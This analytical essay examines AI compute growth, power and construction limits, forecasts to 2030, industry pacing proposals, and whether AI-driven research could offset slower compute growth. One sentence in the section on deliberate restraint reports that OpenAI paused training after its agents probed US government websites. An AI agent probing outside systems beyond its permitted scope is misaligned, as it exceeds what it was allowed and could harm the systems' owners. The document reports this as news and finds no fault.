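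The difficulty is getting power to a particular site soon enough. Companies can build gas or solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten. In 2024, new power plants waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and large transformers could take two years to arrive. Epoch AI therefore expected power to be the first constraint on very large training runs.

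AI's power use has grown considerably faster than Epoch AI projected. North American AI data centres had about 3 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI's central projection was a tenfold increase by 2030, or about 47% a year. At that rate, capacity would have reached about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. The actual figure was probably about twice that. If 72% of the 16 million H100 equivalents in operation were in the United States, and those were as energy-efficient as OpenAI's, the US computing equipment needed about 13 GW.

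Epoch AI's *Data Insights* similarly reported in January 2026 that the world's AI power capacity was comparable to New York State's peak use. The grid problems remain, but companies have worked around them well enough to exceed the forecast.

An AI developer can divide a project among several sites. Anthropic's project has five, ranging from 168 to 430 MW, and the company developing each one already controlled some of what it needed, such as a large grid connection, permits or equipment. Anthropic could get all five built at once instead of waiting for one company to develop a single 1.43 GW site. AI developers can also train one model across several sites, which exchange updates to the model's parameters over fibre-optic cables. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra this way.

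Individual sites have grown quickly too. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that the record for compute has doubled every seven months. By comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every nine months.

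Power could still become the main limit, because data centres can take over existing grid connections and spare capacity only once, and the remaining sources of power may be harder to use. Epoch AI thought that going beyond about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort. For comparison, the United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year.

### The time it takes to build

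Even with money, chips and power available, a data centre takes time to finish. Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion less than planned, because other companies delivered computing capacity late. It cut its 2026 investment forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion for the same reason. United Daily News reports that the late suppliers were companies that rent out AI chips.

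A shortfall of $5 billion is small, and Microsoft expects some of the delayed capacity in the first half of 2027. But the shortfall shows that construction can limit growth even when a rich company wants to spend more. In the same quarter, Microsoft put about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. Processors can start earning money quickly if a building is ready for them.

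In a post reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts that no data centre will have much more computing capacity than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects new sites to restore the growth trend in late 2027 or early 2028. Developers can still add compute at other sites in the meantime, so their total compute could keep growing.

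Long construction times also make the near future easier to predict. Meta will start leasing new data centres in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029, and has agreed to invest 20% of their expected cost of $41 billion. Companies ordered much of the capacity for 2027 before the stock market fell in October 2026, so if finance becomes scarce, the effect on compute will probably be clearest in 2028 and later.

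### Looking back at the forecast for 2030

Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by about 4,000, reaching the forecast size. Epoch AI also estimated how large a run each possible constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run feasible by 2030 (FLOP) |
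|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the calculation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The delays in the last row arise because a computer has to work through a model's layers in order and finish one batch of text before it can use the results to improve the model. More chips can process a larger batch, but beyond a certain size, larger batches hardly speed up learning. A very large run would therefore take too long however many chips it had, though that limit is still far away.

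A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's, which drew 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

The assumptions about hardware have held up well. New compute has grown within the projected range, and power capacity has grown faster than projected. Epoch AI calculated that the run would need almost 20 million H100e and assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's chips, so the world would need about 100 million in total. On the current trend, it will pass that number in 2027. OpenAI would have 20 million in 2028 if its compute grew 2.5-fold a year from its 2025 level.

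Demand for AI also grew as the forecast required. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that investors might pay for further scaling if a model such as GPT-5 generated $20 billion of revenue in its first year. OpenAI's total annualized revenue passed $25 billion in February 2026, six months after GPT-5's release, although that total included revenue from other products.

The assumption that developers would put most of their compute into one training run has proved the least accurate. Epoch AI thought the largest run could use 26% of the world's AI chips, because one company might own about a third and use 80% of those for training. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 11% of the AI compute in operation for all purposes. Half of that served customers, and experiments probably used most of the rest.

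Final training runs have not consistently followed the fourfold trend either. Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by outside estimates, was ahead of the trend in 2025. A developer starting from that level would need to increase training compute about 3.3-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and from that level the required growth is almost sevenfold a year.

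Epoch AI's 2025 study *What will AI look like in 2030?*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, again concluded that scaling was likely to continue through 2030. Physical evidence since then supports this for total compute. A single run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP also looks feasible, but developers now seem less likely to choose to do one by 2030, because they need the same chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

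### Deliberate restraint

Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

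It is unclear whether or when the September pause ended. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of GPT-6.2 Astra and of a newer, unreleased model. It may have resumed training by then, or trained both models largely before the pause.

Short pauses have little effect on the growth of compute. At fourfold growth a year, a company adds only about 5% to its compute in two weeks. During a pause in training, it can still use its chips to serve customers or do safety research. The four large technology companies didn't reduce their investment plans after the pauses. Only Microsoft lowered its forecast in October, and it did so because of the late deliveries.

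An agreement between developers could matter much more. In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for industry coordination on the speed of progress, among other measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. But as Mowshowitz points out on thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus states that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

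OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November, when Pachocki suggested basing shared safety standards on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman hoped developers could agree on common limits, and connected the idea to a White House accord in which they had promised to establish safety standards. Microsoft supported the proposal and published its own result. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with the company's losses, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. These responses have made the companies' progress easier to follow, but none commits a company to stop at a particular perplexity.

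As methods improve, a developer can train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a fixed limit on training compute gradually becomes less effective. A limit on perplexity would still apply, however little compute the model needed. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, supported a perplexity limit partly for this reason, though he was unsure that it was exactly the right measure.

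Developers could also easily avoid the limit by stopping pretraining at the agreed level and putting their remaining compute into reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, which have produced large gains at almost constant perplexity. Regulators would also need a common test text and a way to compare models that split text into different tokens. Because the limit would apply to finished models and not to chip purchases, total compute could keep growing at its current rate even if every developer complied.

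## Would progress slow if compute growth slowed?

AI progress would probably slow if compute grew more slowly, but nobody has yet observed how the best models improve during a long period of slow compute growth. Estimates depend on assumptions about how research works. Under one set of assumptions, a slowdown from about 2028 delays a milestone by two years, and changing those assumptions modestly increases the delay to seven years. Under others, AI systems find better methods fast enough to make up for the missing compute. Some sceptics, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, think that present methods will not reach human-level intelligence however much compute is used.

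### A steady rise with several possible causes

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. According to Epoch AI, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that growth sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. (Anthropic's internal version of the index gives Fable 5.2 179.4.) A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini's 137 in September 2024 reaches 167 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 is about 7 points, or six months, ahead of the trend. The 90% intervals for other recent models extend about 3 points either way, so measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable's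 score is just one data point. With it included, scores have risen by an average of between 16 and 17 points a year since o1 in December 2024.

The index alone can't show how much of the rise came from more compute and how much from better methods. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's ECI score (6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm). A rise of 14 points a year then corresponds to an 8.6-fold yearly increase in effective compute. Developers could achieve this with four times the compute and methods 2.2 times as efficient, with twice the compute and methods 4.3 times as efficient, or with better methods alone. OpenAI's o1 scored about 14 points higher than GPT-4o, roughly the gain expected from an eightfold increase in training compute, but Epoch AI attributes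 its better results to a new training method.

### If compute growth halves

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) predicts how much slower compute growth would delay progress. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a person would need for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at a steady rate.

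Compute lengthens the horizon in two ways in their model. More training compute produces a better model directly, and more experimental compute leads to better methods, which make the training compute go further. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input that matters for finding better methods, and that improvements get harder to find over time. In the long run, the growth of efficiency is then proportional to the growth of experimental compute, which gives

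growth of horizon = a × (growth of training compute + b × growth of experimental compute)

Growth here means the yearly change in the natural logarithm. Comparing models of different sizes gives an estimate of about 0.45 for a, and an earlier study of OpenAI gives about 0.95 for b. If both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, the formula gives horizon growth of 0.454 × 1.95 × 1.39 = 1.23. The horizon then grows 3.4-fold a year and doubles in just under seven months, close to the observed rate. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

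The forecast of future compute combines OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information, with the assumption that compute per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute growth stays near its past rate until 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
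| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because models reach the easier ones while compute is still growing quickly.

The last row covers the case where each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. Whitfill and colleagues checked for this by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the results levelled off slightly at the top of that range. Two families are too few to show whether this levelling off matters, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

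Adding human researchers to the model changes the forecast only a little. If hiring continued at its usual pace, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The assumption about experiments matters much more. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out from the start the possibility that AI researchers could keep up the pace with a fixed amount of compute. Progress also hasn't been as steady as their model requires. Epoch AI found strong evidence that time horizons, the ECI and an index of mathematics tests had all begun rising faster, apparently because of reasoning models. The largest known training runs did not start growing faster at the same time, so a new method can evidently change the relationship between compute and capability.

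Mertens and colleagues also think frontier progress may "significantly slow down" if compute growth slows, because progress would then depend more on better methods. They infer this from their 80–90% figure for compute's share, so the forecast has the same weaknesses as that figure.

Scale-dependent methods could make a slowdown worse. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't increase capability until T exceeds 100. Real methods depend on scale much less than this.

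### Can research labour replace experiments?

AI systems could supply far more research labour than people do now. Whether this would make up for scarce compute depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Suppose research output R depends on labour L, human or AI, and experimental compute E:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for missing compute. When σ is below 1, the amount of compute caps output, no matter how much labour is available.

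For example, suppose labour (L) and compute (E) both start at 1, and AI multiplies labour by ten while compute stays fixed. If labour can easily replace compute (σ = 2, so ρ = ½), output rises to (½ × √10 + ½)², or 4.3. If it can't (σ = ½, so ρ = −1), output rises only to 1/(½ × 1/10 + ½), or 1.8.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Output, σ = 2 | Output, σ = ½ | Output, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
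| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 2.0 | 1 |

If research labor can easily replace compute, researchers could use theory, small tests or closer study of old results to learn most of what they would learn from a large experiment. If substitution is hard, extra researchers mostly add ideas that can't be tested until chips are available.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from changes in their relative prices. Its baseline model suggests that the two are strong substitutes, but the estimate of σ falls to about 0 when the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

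The results differ because they depend on how large useful experiments must be. A developer with four times the compute can run four times as many experiments of a fixed size, but no more than before if each experiment must also be four times as large. Evidence that many methods look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones favours the lower estimate. But Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research compute, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

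Anthropic's progress in 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Its scores kept rising even though most of its final training runs stayed far below the old compute trend. However, its spending on compute for research and training grew quickly, so its progress shows that a developer can advance without much larger final runs, but not that it can do so without more experiments.

People could also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour in research, but leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training. In the model, better technology gives developers more AI research per unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, the remaining human tasks limit how much faster research can go. If people still had to do a tenth of the work and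 every task were essential, making all the other tasks instantaneous would speed up research at most tenfold.

### How much AI already speeds up research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing their own code to working with agents that can write entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two measurements from it. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

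Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, and workers' estimates of their productivity aren't much better. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated that their productivity gains from AI were 1.4- to 2-fold, and Anthropic's staff reported about fourfold gains with Mythos Preview. But an influential 2025 METR study found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

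An estimate for research as a whole would be more useful. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, says METR found that Anthropic's internal models make its AI progress about twice as fast, though the estimate has many uncertainties. The ECI scores are compatible with this, since Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points higher than Fable 5 had five months earlier, a rate of about 28 points a year, or twice the trend. But two scores with errors of about 3 points each are weak evidence, and Anthropic was also buying much more compute at the time.

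Results on small models suggest that agents find the easy improvements first. *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*, published by Faster, Please!, reports that the researcher Andrej Karpathy gave his small language model Nanochat to an agent, which cut its training time by 18% without his help. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, another small model. In a single run, the agent found cheap improvements early, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly.

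### When progress could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues also ask when AI could keep speeding up its own development with no growth in compute or human staff. Better methods produce a more capable model, which helps researchers find further improvements. To measure the strength of this loop, they multiply three quantities:

- the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more research effort, which they set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
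- the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, which is unknown
- the ECI points gained from each unit of ln(efficiency), about 6.5

Progress accelerates if the product is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. At exactly 1, methods keep improving at a constant rate. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each ECI point.

A rough comparison uses the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start of that period and a fourfold gain by the end, each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because staff are likely to overestimate their gains and labour is only one input to research.

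The result depends heavily on how fast methods are assumed to improve. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the threshold is 15%. By the same formula, a sixfold gain would lower it to 9% and a tenfold gain to 7%. Estimates of the yearly gain cover that whole range, which is wide enough to reverse the conclusion.

The gain per point may also have risen recently above the 9% average. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 19%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the agents had recently become much more useful.

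An acceleration could still end. When substitution is hard, as in the table, raising labour from 10 to 100 adds less than a tenth to output. Some improvements also have limits. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Agents may also improve quickly at tasks that programs can score, such as making training cheaper, without improving as much at other work.

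Cunningham and Whitfill wrote in a 2026 research note for METR that the calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That system might still need a growing supply of chips, so his forecast doesn't directly address a compute slowdown.

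### The sceptics of scaling

LeCun argues that predicting text teaches a model too little about the physical world. He expects human-level intelligence to require systems that build an internal model of the world, largely from observation, and use it to plan. Marcus argues that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data and that developers will have to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. If either is right, a compute slowdown would delay higher test scores, but the date of human-level AI would depend on a breakthrough in methods.

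Models have since exceeded several earlier predictions by Marcus and LeCun. In a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that scaling was running into its limits. GPT-4 scored 126 on the ECI a year later, and Fable 5.2 has since scored 174. In January 2022, LeCun said that even a far more powerful text-trained model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later chatbots answered such questions correctly.

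LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a 0.1% chance of an uncorrectable error, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but models can notice and repair mistakes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to write an operating system that starts up and runs on a laptop.

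In June 2022, Marcus listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. Two of those predictions now look doubtful: that AI would not reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description, and that it would not convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Denar.mk reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 converted the famously long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into such a form. But converting one proof doesn't show that the model could convert arbitrary proofs, and a large program that runs, such as an operating system, may still contain many bugs.

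His prediction that AI would not be able to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen still stands, though models are improving at related skills. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and that it could handle tasks it had never been explicitly trained for. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't learn about physical action, but a simulation is much simpler than a real kitchen.

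The broader claim about human-level intelligence also remains open. Sceptics can point out that scores rose by only 6 points a year without reasoning training, so scaling up the older approach brought slower progress. Today's systems use reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools such as proof checkers, and people disagree about whether this counts as scaling or as the new method the sceptics asked for.

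### Observations that would separate the views

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast and the more optimistic view differ on what happens to research when experimental compute becomes scarce. A long slowdown in compute growth, while AI research labour kept growing, would test this. For example, growth in both training and experimental compute might fall from fourfold to twofold a year. At 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, fourfold growth contributes 9 of the current 14 points a year, and better methods contribute the other 5.

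| Effect of the slowdown on methods | ECI points a year |
|---|---|
| Progress in methods slows in proportion to experimental compute | 7 |
| Methods keep improving 2.2-fold a year | 9.5 |
| AI research raises the improvement in methods to 4.3-fold a year | 14 |

With errors of about 3 points in each score, a year or two of results could distinguish gains of 7 points a year from 14, but distinguishing 7 from 9.5 would take longer. The reason compute growth slowed would also matter. If investors cut spending because new models disappointed them, slow progress would have caused the slower compute growth and might also result from it.

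Developers could learn more now. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Doubling may be too small a change to be informative, because in the formula above, doubling labour alone raises output by 46% when substitution is easy and by 33% when it is hard. A tenfold increase in labour would show a much clearer difference, and AI agents make an experiment of that size affordable.

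The ECI can't settle the dispute with LeCun and Marcus, because developers can train models for the kinds of task it measures. A better test would give people and models the same brief experience of an unfamiliar job, for which no training tasks had been built, and compare how well they learned. The sceptics' case would weaken if the gap between people and models closed steadily as developers used more compute, and would be much stronger if the gap stayed wide while benchmark scores kept rising.
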